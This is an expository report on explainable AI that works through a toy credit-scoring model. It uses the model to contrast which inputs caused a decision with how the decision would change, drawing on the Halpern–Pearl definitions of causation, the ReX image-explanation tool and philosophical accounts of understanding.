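# Explaining and Understanding Opaque Machine-Learning Models: What Caused an Output, and How It Would Change

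## Two questions about an opaque model

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to help people understand what machine-learning models do. These models now help diagnose diseases, decide on loans and estimate whether offenders will reoffend. Many are so complicated that not even their developers know why they produce the outputs they do. According to Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, one of the field's central challenges is to help people understand why a model produces a specific output.

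Someone affected by such an output may want to know which inputs produced it, or what the model would output if the inputs were different. Answering the first question often does not answer the second. Even if late payments did cause a loan application to be rejected, clearing them might not get it approved. Credit scoring is a convenient example because lenders have long scored applicants by formula and because US law requires a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons.

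### From an application to a decision

A machine-learning model is a function that turns inputs into an output. Each input, such as income or the number of late payments, is called a feature. In supervised learning, developers collect past cases with known outcomes and choose a broad family of candidate functions. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, then repeatedly adjusts the function's numerical settings to shrink the average gap between its predictions and the recorded outcomes. Finally, the developers test the result on cases they held back. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes supervised learning for neural networks.

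Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, describe the lender's version in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. The lender has records of each past customer's features at the time of application and whether the customer defaulted within some period, say a year. It uses these records to fit a function p(x), which estimates the probability that an applicant with features x will default. It also picks a threshold τ and approves an application only if p(x) is at or below τ.

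The score is the estimate p(x), or any number that rises and falls with it, and the decision is the resulting yes or no. Training produces the score, but people at the bank choose the threshold and can move it without changing the model. Nair and colleagues caution that the real process is usually more complex and may end with a person who uses the model's result as guidance. The example below leaves that person out.

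### What makes a model opaque

Some scoring functions are easy to follow. A traditional scorecard gives an applicant points for each characteristic and adds them up, and a clerk could check the sum. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) contrasts the scorecard with gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees of yes-or-no rules. In these models, the effect of heavy borrowing on the score can vary with payment history, the age of the credit file and other entries, and no table of points lists all these dependencies.

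Publishing the whole function would not remove this opacity. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, use the example of an 18-layer neural network that sorts mammograms by breast density. Someone could deduce the network's classification of an image from the weights on all its connections and the numbers that encode the image. Erasmus and colleagues count this deduction as a genuine explanation, in a sense long familiar to philosophers of science, but one that most users would find extremely hard to understand. Stein and Raidl similarly argue that developers have full access to the learning process but still may not understand how the network learns. They distinguish this "learning opacity" from "prediction opacity", which is ignorance of the real-world patterns that the finished function encodes. Only the finished function matters for the two questions here.

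Opacity is also relative to a person. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) quotes Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Taken strictly, that would make almost any long computation opaque to almost everyone. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) offers a more practical test, which is whether someone can follow the computational steps within a reasonable time. Below, an opaque model means a trained model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose computation they cannot follow. A rejected applicant commonly sees only their own application and the answer to it.

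### A toy credit model

From here on, the example is a small invented model with four features. Each feature is 0 or 1, where 1 marks a fault in the applicant's credit record.

| Feature | Meaning of the value 1 | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| H | Short credit history | 4, but only together with U |
| U | High utilisation: the applicant is using much of the available credit | 4, but only together with H |
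| D | Delinquency: the applicant has fallen behind on payments | 3 |
| I | Recent inquiries: lenders have lately requested the applicant's record | 2.5 |

The score is

s = 4HU + 3D + 2.5I

and the lender refuses credit when s exceeds 3.5. The applicant has all four faults, so s = 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5, and the lender refuses. The three effects come from an example by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*; the threshold of 3.5 is an addition to it.

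The first term is what statisticians call an interaction. It is a product, so it adds 4 only if H and U are both 1. An applicant with a short history and little debt doesn't get those points, and neither does one with a long history and cards near their limits.

The score measures the log-odds of default. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. In an illustration from Sudjianto and Burakov, the default probability rises from 10 to 20 percent, which multiplies the odds by 2.25, from 1/9 to 1/4. The natural logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81, so the log-odds rise by 0.81. Adding to the log-odds means multiplying the odds. Nair and colleagues prefer this scale because a model is likely to have a simpler form on it.

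More exactly, s is the applicant's log-odds of default minus those of a reference applicant. The reference applicant has none of the four faults, so their s is 0 and the lender approves them. If the model gave them a 1 percent chance of default, the threshold of 3.5 would correspond to a default probability of about 25 percent, and the applicant's s of 9.5 to one above 99 percent. Delinquency alone multiplies the odds by about 20. These numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and were not estimated from loan data.

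The applicant can now ask both questions. "Which of my faults produced the refusal?" is about a run of the model that happened, while "What would the answer have been with a different application?" is about hypothetical runs. Baron points out that asking the first kind of question means asking what made the model return one output rather than another. Even in the toy case, the applicant could ask why the score was 9.5 rather than 0, or why the lender refused the application rather than approving it. These questions can have different answers because every score above 3.5 leads to refusal.

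The what-if question can be asked about many applications. Four features with two values each allow 16 applications, so this applicant has 15 alternatives to consider. Twenty such features would allow more than a million. The lender can run any of them through its model, opaque or not, to get the result, but the applicant has to predict it. The toy model is not opaque because its formula is visible, so readers can use the formula to check any explanation of the model's behaviour.

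### Causes in the model and causes in the world

"What caused the refusal?" is a question about a computation, but it is easy to confuse with the question of why people fail to repay. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, and stress that this implies nothing about causal relations outside the computer. They distinguish the true features of a person or object from the values entered into the algorithm. These normally match, but an analyst can enter a 0 in the delinquency field, leave the other three entries alone and read off the new score, while the applicant's actual missed payments do not change. The analyst can work out how such a change affects the output without knowing why people fail to repay.

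Economists study what makes people default. Ganong and Noel (2023), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, studied borrowers who owed more on their mortgages than their homes were worth. They attribute 70 percent of the defaults in this group solely to negative life events that reduced household cash flow, only 6 percent solely to the excess debt, and the remaining 24 percent to the two combined. None of the toy model's four features is a life event. Delinquency may well result from one, and a lender's model can use it to predict default, because training rewards the use of any feature that correlates with default. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) notes that a variable that does not cause the real outcome can therefore still cause the prediction. People can exploit this. Avasarala (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*,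 gives the example of someone who opens dummy credit card accounts, which raises their credit score without improving their ability to repay.

A predictor may also make little use of a feature that strongly affects the real outcome. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) simulated small worlds in which they knew every causal relation, trained a predictor on data from each, and compared the features it relied on with those that would change the real outcome. In one world, a first variable affects the outcome only through a second. Changing the first would change the outcome a great deal, but the predictor makes little use of it because it already has the second. A lost job that leads to missed payments and then to default would fit this pattern. In another world, the feature is an effect of the outcome, so the predictor relies on it heavily even though changing it would not affect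 the outcome.

Sudjianto and Burakov add a distinction that matters to credit analysts in particular, between how much an entry contributes to an applicant's score and how much it reveals about the risk of default. The distinction holds even before anyone considers real-world causes. Late payments, inquiries and high utilisation are overlapping signs of financial stress. Once an analyst knows the payment history and the inquiries, utilisation may add little information about default, although the model assigns it a large share of the applicant's disadvantage. In the extreme case, where a file holds two copies of the same delinquency flag, neither copy adds any information to the other, however informative the delinquency is.

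Both questions about the refused loan are about the model. Their answers cannot show whether the lender was right about the applicant, or whether a change that flips the decision would make the applicant a better risk. They also do not establish what the applicant is able to change, which Baron treats as another separate question. For example, age may affect a score, but applicants cannot lower their age.

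### One decision and the whole model

A rejected applicant wants to know about one decision, while a regulator may want to know how the model treats applications in general. Researchers call an explanation of a single output "local" and a description of the model's overall behaviour "global". Erasmus and colleagues treat the distinction as relative, calling one explanation local compared with another if it covers only part of what the other covers. They imagine a network that has learned to output the absolute value of its input. The function |x| describes the network for all inputs. The simpler function x works just as well for positive inputs but gives the wrong output for every negative one.

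In the toy model, the formula for s is the global description, and the sum 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5 is a local account of one applicant's score. Anyone who has the formula can work out what happens to any application. A reader who has only the sum might reasonably guess that the 4 belongs to a single fault, or that H and U each add 2, and couldn't tell from the sum that the guess was wrong. Answering the what-if question for one applicant requires knowing what the model outputs for inputs that this applicant did not submit.

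### Rival uses of "explain", "interpret" and "understand"

The literature uses these words in several incompatible senses. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, observes that some authors distinguish interpretability from explainability while others use the terms interchangeably. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 participants from industry and academia considered the terms interchangeable. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, argues that the ambiguity lets some of the field's defenders change their position when criticized.

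The differences are partly a matter of vocabulary. For Erasmus and colleagues, a hopelessly complicated explanation is still an explanation. Whether anyone understands it depends partly on the person, and interpretation means turning it into a more understandable explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) instead uses "interpretation" for the later step of assigning meaning to an explanation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) requires more of an explanation. Following the philosopher James Woodward, it holds that explaining something means identifying what made a difference to it, answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and making some degree of control possible. On that view, someone who could name the causes of the refusal but could not answer any what-if question would have explained it only in part.

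Baron uses "causal understanding" more narrowly, to mean correctly identifying the inputs that caused a model to return one output rather than another. A person who identifies at least one cause has partial causal understanding, and a person who identifies all of them and names no false ones has full causal understanding. Baron expects genuine understanding to bring an ability to draw accurate inferences about similar cases, but does not include that ability in the definition of causal understanding.

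This report uses two narrower terms to distinguish the questions. *Causal attribution* means identifying which inputs produced a particular output, so it corresponds to Baron's causal understanding. *Counterfactual anticipation* means correctly predicting what the model would output if its inputs changed. An explanation is anything that someone offers in answer to either question, correct or not. The report uses "interpretability" only when describing other authors' use of the word. Flaxman and colleagues use "causal attribution" for finding the causes of the real outcome, such as default, but here it always refers to causes of the model's output.

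## What makes an input a cause of the output

Lawyers commonly test for causes by asking whether one event would have happened but for another. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, notes that most recent definitions of causation start from the same idea. For the refused applicant, a but-for cause is a fault whose correction alone would have led to approval. The applicant has all four faults and a score of 9.5, and the lender refuses anyone above 3.5. The table gives the score after one or two faults are corrected.

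| Faults corrected | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| H, or U, or both | 5.5 | Refusal |
| D | 6.5 | Refusal |
| I | 7 | Refusal |
| D and I | 4 | Refusal |
| D and either H or U | 2.5 | Approval |
| I and either H or U | 3 | Approval |

At least some of the faults must have caused the rejection, because the lender would have approved an otherwise identical application with none of them. But correcting any single fault leaves the score at 5.5 or higher, so under the but-for test, none of them counts as a cause.

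### Overdetermination

The test fails because the applicant has more faults than a refusal takes. H and U together add 4, which is enough. D and I together add 5.5, which is also enough. If neither pair is complete, the score never exceeds 3. The lender's rule therefore comes down to

refuse if (H and U) or (D and I),

which covers 7 of the 16 possible applications. This applicant meets both conditions, so correcting a fault in one pair leaves the other pair to produce the refusal.

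Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. In one of Halpern's examples, lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a lit match in it, and either alone would have burned the forest down. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) imagine a candidate who wins by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, but it would be odd to conclude that the votes did not cause the victory.

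The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test counts a factor as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Short credit history counts as a cause because H and U together suffice for refusal, but U alone does not. The other three faults qualify in the same way. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of this test agrees with the more general definition that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl.

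### What counts as changing an input

All these tests involve supposing that an input had been different, and that supposition needs a precise meaning. Manipulability theories hold, roughly, that changing a cause is a way of changing its effect. Older versions relied on the idea of free human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* argues that this idea is inadequate and that the idea of an intervention, which Pearl and Woodward formulated in different ways, works better.

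Pearl's version uses a causal model, a set of variables with an equation for each that determines its value from the others. Factors outside the model, together called the context, supply the starting values. In the credit example, the context is the application, which fixes H, U, D and I. The lender's rule then fixes the decision. To intervene on D, an analyst replaces its equation with D = 0, leaves the other equations unchanged and recomputes the decision.

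Buijsman's *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* quotes Woodward's conditions for a change to count as an intervention and applies them to machine learning. Suppose an analyst types a 0 into the delinquency field of a credit-scoring model. This edit must change the entry and, while in force, stop it from depending on whatever normally determines it, such as the credit bureau's records. The edit must affect the score only through that entry. It must also be statistically independent of anything that affects the score by another route, so the analyst must not, for example, edit only the files of people with long credit histories.

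Real-life changes often break these conditions. A second applicant has a short history, a delinquency and recent inquiries but low utilisation, and so scores 5.5. Setting D to 0 lowers the score to 2.5, and the lender approves. But if the applicant clears the arrears by running up a credit card, U goes from 0 to 1 as D goes from 1 to 0, and the score rises to 6.5. The delinquency did cause the refusal, but clearing it this way was not an intervention on delinquency alone.

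### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

Halpern and Pearl published their definition of an actual cause in 2001 and updated it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. In all three versions, a candidate cause (the values of one or more variables) must meet three conditions:

- Occurrence: the candidate cause and the outcome both actually happened.
- Dependence: the outcome depends on the candidate cause, in a sense that differs between the versions.
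- Minimality: no smaller part of the candidate would do. Without this condition, as Halpern remarks, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping it and sneezing.

The original version lets the analyst apply the but-for test in a contingency, a situation where some of the other variables have values they did not actually have. H passes this test in a contingency where the applicant had no delinquency (D is 0), because the score is then 6.5 if H is 1 and 2.5 if H is 0, which changes the outcome. To keep contingencies from creating causes too easily, the definition also requires the outcome to persist in the contingency when the candidate has its actual value, even if the analyst returns any of the variables outside the contingency to their actual values. H meets this requirement too, so short history is a cause of the refusal. U passes with the same contingency, and D and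 I pass with a contingency where H is 0. The refusal therefore has four causes under the original definition, although it had none under the but-for test.

The original definition also counts some inputs as causes when it shouldn't. Because the second applicant's utilisation is low, a short history adds nothing to the score. But in the contingency where U is 1 and D is 0, H decides the outcome, so it qualifies as a cause. Hopkins and Pearl had found the same fault using an example in which A loads B's gun, B does not fire, and C shoots a prisoner dead. Under the original definition, A's loading of the gun is a cause of the death. The 2005 update requires the outcome to persist even if the analyst makes only some of the changes in the contingency. If only D changes to 0, the second applicant's score is 2.5 and the applicant is no longer refused, so H does not qualify under the update.

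The modified definition lets the analyst hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. In the toy model, holding them fixed makes no difference, because no feature's entry depends on another's, so the unaltered entries keep their values anyway. A cause in this model is therefore a minimal set of entries whose change reverses the decision. For the first applicant there are four such sets: H and D, H and I, U and D, and U and I. Each set contains one fault from each of the two pairs that suffice for refusal, so every fault is part of a cause but none is a cause by itself.

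All three versions agree about but-for causes. Halpern also proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a full cause under both earlier ones. The remaining difference is whether to call the lightning a cause of the fire or part of a cause. Under the modified definition, the lightning and the match are each a cause if the fire needed both, but only the two together are a cause if either would have been enough. Halpern considers this distinction an advantage of the modified definition. He thinks one can show that a definition of causation is useful, but not prove it right.

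Holding variables at their actual values matters once a model has intermediate steps. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Had she not thrown, Billy's would have broken it. Halpern's model includes a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle, and its actual value is 0. With that variable held at 0, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because it makes no difference to the bottle whichever variables are held at their actual values.

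A lender's program could have the same structure. Suppose it first checks for H and U and refuses at once if it finds both. Otherwise it checks for D and I. This program makes the same decision as the toy model on all 16 applications, but for the first applicant the second check never ran. If we hold that check's result at "no refusal", correcting either H or U leads to approval. H and U are now each a cause, while D and I are not even parts of a cause. The answer to every what-if question about the application is the same for this program and the original rule, so someone who can see only inputs and outputs cannot tell which one is in use, or therefore which list of causes is correct.

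Even a full set of equations may not determine what caused an outcome. Halpern discusses an assassin who decides not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard who puts in an antidote anyway. The man survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, just as the forest burns if there is lightning or a match. Yet most people would deny that the antidote caused the man's survival. In the 2008 paper, Halpern concludes that a theory of causation also needs defaults, meaning assumptions about what normally happens. Under a later version of this proposal, the analyst can disregard situations that are not at least as normal as what happened. The antidote matters only if the coffee is poisoned, which is such a situation, so the analyst can disregard the antidote.

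### Degrees of responsibility

Under the original definition, each of the 11 voters is a cause of an 11–0 victory, and each of the winner's voters is a cause of a 6–5 victory. To distinguish these cases, Chockler and Halpern define a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor. A factor that is not a cause has degree 0. In the 6–5 election, each of the winner's votes is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch first, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6.

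In the toy model, k is 1 for every fault. Correcting either D or I makes H and U each decisive, and correcting either H or U makes D and I each decisive. All four therefore have a responsibility of 1/2. Halpern's later formula, designed for the modified definition, divides 1 by the number of variables in the cause plus the number held fixed. The smallest causes here contain two variables and hold nothing fixed, so this formula also gives 1/2.

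Delinquency and inquiries have equal degrees of responsibility, even though delinquency adds 3 to the score and inquiries add only 2.5, because responsibility for the decision depends on which combinations cross the threshold, not on how far they cross it. If delinquency added 4 instead of 3, it would be enough for refusal without the inquiries. Its responsibility would stay at 1/2, while that of the inquiries would fall to 0.

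The degrees of responsibility also do not show which pairs of corrections would lead to approval. An applicant who knows only that all four faults have a responsibility of 1/2 can tell that a second correction is necessary, but not that correcting D and H would succeed while correcting D and I would fail. Four of the six possible pairs lead to approval, and the list of causes under the modified definition identifies them.

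### Refused rather than approved

So far the outcome has been refusal, with approval as the only alternative. A score has many alternatives, and its causes depend on which one we compare it with. The delinquency is the only minimal explanation of why the score is 9.5 rather than 6.5. The inquiries explain why it is 9.5 rather than 7, and either H or U explains why it is 9.5 rather than 5.5. To explain why it is 9.5 rather than 0, we need the delinquency, the inquiries, and either H or U.

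The score of 9.5 therefore has a but-for cause for some contrasts but not for others. An explanation of what "caused the score" may be correct about the score but misleading about the decision, because removing any one fault would have left the decision unchanged.

The inputs also need a contrast. Buijsman states what-if claims about models in the form "had the input been x′ instead of x". An input that can only be 0 or 1 has one alternative, but an income of 30,000 has many, and the Halpern–Pearl definitions require only that some alternative value would change the outcome. If a lender would approve the applicant at 300,000 but not at 40,000, the income of 30,000 is a but-for cause of the refusal, but knowing this is of little use to an applicant who hopes for a modest raise.

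### Necessity and sufficiency

A person who asks for an explanation may want to know which facts about the application guaranteed a refusal, in addition to which ones it depended on. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use a definition of Halpern's that combines the two. It is relative to a set of contexts, meaning the situations that the person asking considers possible. A set of input values explains an output if it meets these conditions:

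- Sufficiency: fixing those values produces the output in every context under consideration, whatever the other inputs are.
- Necessity: in every such context where the values and the output both occur, at least one of the values is a cause of the output or part of one.
- Minimality: no smaller set of the values meets both conditions.

The values and the output must also occur together in at least one of the contexts. If all 16 applications are possible, the refusal has two explanations: short history with high utilisation, and delinquency with inquiries. Each of these pairs suffices for refusal, whereas the pairs that counted as causes combine one fault from each. An applicant who receives the first explanation and corrects the utilisation will still be refused.

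The choice of contexts can shorten an explanation. If the person asking already knows about the delinquency and considers only applications that have one, the inquiries alone explain the refusal, because every applicant with both is refused.

Chockler and Halpern criticize Mothilal and colleagues' (2021) adaptation of the necessity condition as too strict, because it requires some part of the explanation to be a complete cause in every context. Suppose there are three voters, A, B and C, any one of whom can elect a candidate. A's vote explains the victory under Halpern's definition, but under the stricter one only all three votes together do. In the toy model, the stricter condition would rule out both two-fault explanations and require three faults. For models whose inputs do not depend on one another, Chockler and Halpern prove that Halpern's necessity condition holds automatically if his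 other conditions do, provided that some change to the inputs would alter the output.

Few explanations of real models hold without exception, so the definition has a probabilistic version. A partial explanation has a "goodness" of (α, β), where α is a lower bound on the probability that necessity holds, given that the values and the output occur, and β is a lower bound on the probability that fixing the values produces the output. If all 16 applications are equally likely, delinquency alone explains refusal with goodness (0.8, 0.625). The first number is 0.8 because delinquency is a cause of refusal, or part of one, in four of the five refused applications with a delinquency. The exception is the applicant with H, U and D but no inquiries. The second is 0.625 because fixing D at 1 leads to refusal in 10 of the 16 contexts.

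These probabilities can be misleadingly high when the output is common. Chockler and Halpern discuss a classifier that looks for brain tumours in scans and nearly always returns "no tumor". Almost any pixel value occurs with that output, so a single pixel could score well on both measures. They propose calculating the probabilities over patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring values of α and β very close to 1. An explanation would then have to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites. Similarly, an explanation that guarantees approval in the toy model has to rule out both routes to refusal. Low utilisation alone does not do this, but low utilisation together with no delinquency does.

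### Finding explanations in practice

With four features, anyone can check all the combinations by hand. But an image has thousands of pixels, and Chockler and Halpern call brute force infeasible for all but very small images in the published version of their paper. One run of the classifier against a fixed background is enough to show that a set of pixels suffices. Showing that the set is minimal is harder, because it may require testing every subset, and 30 pixels have more than a billion. In the toy model, an extra fault never lowers the score, so it is enough to try removing faults one at a time. This shortcut isn't guaranteed to work for a neural network, because adding pixels can also change its answer back.

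Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, prove that checking an explanation is co-NP-complete. A method that could always do this quickly could also be used to check quickly that a logical formula is false whatever values its variables take, and no known method does that quickly in every case. Their tool, ReX, therefore computes approximate explanations.

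ReX also uses a simpler definition than the one above. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that gets the original label when a fixed masking value replaces all the other pixels. The set need not get that label when the other pixels take different values. Chockler and colleagues show that such a set is an actual cause under the modified definition, but of a different event, the fully masked image's failure to get the label. If masking sets an entry to 0, the pair H and U is a minimal change that would turn the reference applicant's approval into a refusal, but not a minimal change that would turn the actual applicant's refusal into an approval.

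ReX first cuts the image at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier on the combinations of masked and unmasked rectangles. It gives each rectangle a responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other rectangles that it must mask before the label depends on this one. It then cuts up the rectangles that matter and repeats the process until the pieces contain fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same responsibility. The results from a single way of cutting the image can be misleading, so by default ReX averages the results from 20 random starts. Finally, it adds pixels to a blank image in order of responsibility, highest first, until the classifier returns the original label. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of pixels, rather than doubling with each added pixel.

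Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools on four sets of images. ReX's explanations for two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and ConvNext, covered 3 to 4 percent of the image on average. For ResNet50 on the ImageNet photographs, they covered 3.3 percent, compared with 6.5 percent for LIME and 67 percent for KernelSHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which measure each feature's average contribution. ReX took about six seconds per image, including extracting the final set.

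The results were less favourable for a vision transformer, a different type of network. ReX's explanations were still the smallest, but they covered 14 to 22 percent of the image. LIME did better than ReX on all four image sets in a test that adds pixels in order of importance and measures how quickly the classifier's confidence rises. The size comparison favours ReX, because only ReX is designed to find minimal sufficient sets, and the researchers had to extract such sets from the other tools' rankings. Nobody can compute the true minimum for a photograph, so the experiments don't show how close ReX's sets are to minimal.

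In another test, the researchers pasted black patches onto photographs without changing the label. With ResNet50, 97 percent of the average ReX explanation lay outside the patch. But KernelSHAP's explanations scored 92 percent while covering two thirds of the image, so ReX's score is less impressive than it sounds.

Overdetermination also occurred in the photographs. In one picture of a starfish, ReX found four separate regions that were each sufficient for the label. A common test of explanations deletes the most important pixels first and treats a rapid fall in the classifier's confidence as the sign of a good explanation. Confidence fell slowly for the starfish because deleting one sufficient region leaves three others, which is the same problem that overdetermination causes for the but-for test. Chockler and colleagues conclude that a slow decline does not indicate a bad explanation.

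They also defend treating pixels as causally independent, arguing that covering one part of an image does not alter the rest. Chockler and Halpern had been more cautious, suggesting that pixels may have causal connections that good explanations must account for. The two positions are compatible if the first is about the data that enter the classifier and the second is about the scene in the photograph. For a credit model, the corresponding distinction is between the entries on the form and the applicant's finances.

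### Whether a model contains causes at all

Buijsman objects to describing a model's inputs as causes of its outputs. He argues that a trained model approximates a mathematical function, so its outputs follow from its inputs as 4 follows from 2 + 2, which involves no causation. Erasmus and colleagues describe feeding a mammogram into a network as a causal process. Buijsman accepts that running the model on a computer involves causal processes, but denies that these are what people want explained. The same software can run on many machines, and a fault in one machine's memory would explain that machine's output without revealing anything about the model.

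The earlier tests are still useful, and every calculation above for the toy model holds on either view. Buijsman argues that outputs still depend on inputs in the sense that matters for explanation, and that changing an input meets all of Woodward's conditions once the word "cause" is removed from them. The easiest way to find out what output a different input would give is to run the model on it. As long as the program has no bugs and the hardware works, the physical run gives the same answer as the abstract function.

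It is harder to establish the direction of causation. Causes explain their effects and not the reverse, but an equation can be read both ways. Buijsman points out that we cannot always settle the direction by checking whether only the inputs determine a unique answer. Many applications lead to refusal, but methods that find the nearest input with a desired output can return a single input for a given output. He uses the order of execution instead. Any computer that runs the program must process the application before it reaches the decision, and overwriting the decision does not alter the application.

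That solution relies on the steps of a program, which a function does not have. The lender's program that stops after its first check computes the same function as the rule that considers all four faults together. There is a fact about whether the first pair of faults pre-empted the second if the model is the program, but not if it is only the function. Finding that fact takes more than inputs and outputs. On either view, the lender's decision about any other application would be the same. For Buijsman, a main benefit of studying how outputs depend on inputs is that it helps people anticipate what a model will do in new situations.

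## Understanding as the ability to predict a model

Several philosophers think the ability to predict what something would do in new situations is a large part of understanding it, and some think understanding consists entirely of this ability. They had sciences like physics and climatology in mind, but their accounts apply to a lender's model with little change.

### Answering what-if questions

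Woodward judges explanations by whether they help people answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), illustrates this with someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth but has never thought about how. This person can name the cause but cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after a volcanic eruption as large as Krakatoa's in 1883. Páez concludes that they know why the earth is warming without understanding why. An applicant who has learned only that all four faults contributed to the refusal is in a similar position.

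The philosopher Henk de Regt sets a more specific requirement. According to Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an adequate explanation of it based on an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible to people who can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. A loan officer who puts each application into the formula s = 4HU + 3D + 2.5I will get every score right, but may have to redo the sum each time. This officer doesn't meet de Regt's requirement. An officer who has noticed two routes to refusal does, because they can see at once that clearing a delinquency won't help someone with a short history and high utilisation.

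What counts as intelligible can change. Páez's later chapter *Axe the X in XAI* quotes de Regt's example of gravity. In the seventeenth century, scientists found mechanics intelligible only if bodies acted on each other by contact, but after Newton's success they came to accept action at a distance.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding* (2015), go further and identify understanding with the ability to make correct what-if inferences, including inferences about how to bring about a desired result. The more of these inferences a person gets right, and the more precisely, the more the person understands, although some inferences matter more than others. For example, an applicant may care more about the effect of paying down a credit card this year than about the effect of a longer credit history. On this account, we can find out whether an applicant's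 mental model of the lender is correct by checking their predictions, without observing the mental model directly.

Ylikoski had been more cautious in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), which treats the ability to predict as only one criterion of understanding. Science requires people to put their knowledge into words, and they can sometimes predict how a thing will behave without being able to do so. Alison Hills's account, which Beisbart also describes, lists six abilities, including inferring what would happen if the facts were slightly different and giving the right explanation when told only the outcome. Hills therefore requires something close to both counterfactual anticipation and causal attribution.

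### Explanation or understanding

Páez uses accounts of understanding by de Regt and by Kuorikoski and Ylikoski to argue that AI researchers should seek understanding rather than explanation. In the philosophy of science, an explanation traditionally has to be true. Páez thinks nobody can meet that standard for the output of an opaque model, but that people can still learn to predict the model, repair it or even game it. Researchers can test whether people have learned these skills, and can design different aids for different users. A parole officer, for example, doesn't need a developer's expertise. Páez proposes renaming the field "understandable AI".

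Kuorikoski and Ylikoski require the what-if inferences to be correct, so they do not relax the demand for truth in this way. Páez objects that many what-if claims cannot be checked against observation. That is a reasonable worry about an eruption that never happened, but anyone with access to a trained model can enter the changed application and see the result. We can therefore require people's predictions about a model to be correct, even if they use a simplification to reach them.

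Erasmus and colleagues defend the opposite view, that neural networks are explainable however complex they are. Their example is a steel bearing that moves across a table. A simple explanation is that magnets attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet close. A physicist could replace that law with more detailed laws of magnetism and motion that together imply it, and add measurements of distance and friction. The result is harder to understand, but the movement still follows from laws and facts, so it is still an explanation. Similarly, adding weights to a network makes the deduction of its output longer without making it invalid. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability is really a trade-off between accuracy and understandability.

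They also hold that understanding something requires being able to explain it, but that people can explain things without understanding them. *No Understanding without Explanation* (Strevens, 2013) defends a similar claim, that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it. Grasping an explanation takes more than knowing it. Someone might know Newton's laws, and know on good authority that they imply Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but fail to see how. Strevens would say that this person does not understand Kepler's laws.

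Peter Lipton had offered a counterexample in which someone plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. They may come to understand why planets sometimes appear to move backwards but be unable to say why. Lipton argued that a person must be able to make an explanation explicit, so this person has understanding without an explanation. Strevens replies that the person has grasped an explanation but can't articulate it, while Páez sides with Lipton.

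The two camps are closer than their slogans make them sound. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski think successful explanations give people the ability to answer what-if questions. Strevens has come to treat grasping as an ability too. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024), he holds that people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. He also accepts a further kind of understanding, the ability to use a theory to explain a range of phenomena, which comes in degrees. The loan officer who can account for all 16 decisions has something like this understanding. The main disagreement about opaque models is whether they have true explanations to grasp.

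### Whether a true explanation is available

Páez argues that the thesis of Erasmus and colleagues is trivial if an explanation is whatever produced the output, known or unknown, because every output then has one. If an explanation is a true description of what produced the output, he thinks the thesis is false because nobody can supply that description. Erasmus and colleagues do mean a description. They say that calls for explainable AI are not calls for explanations that exist whether or not anyone can state them.

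Páez's main reason is that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers. His argument relies on identifiability, a property that a model has if a large enough training set would rule out all but one setting of its parameters. Neural networks often lack this property because swapping some of their hidden units, along with the connections, gives a different parameter setting with the same outputs. Páez concludes that nobody can verify which of the equivalent models produced a given output.

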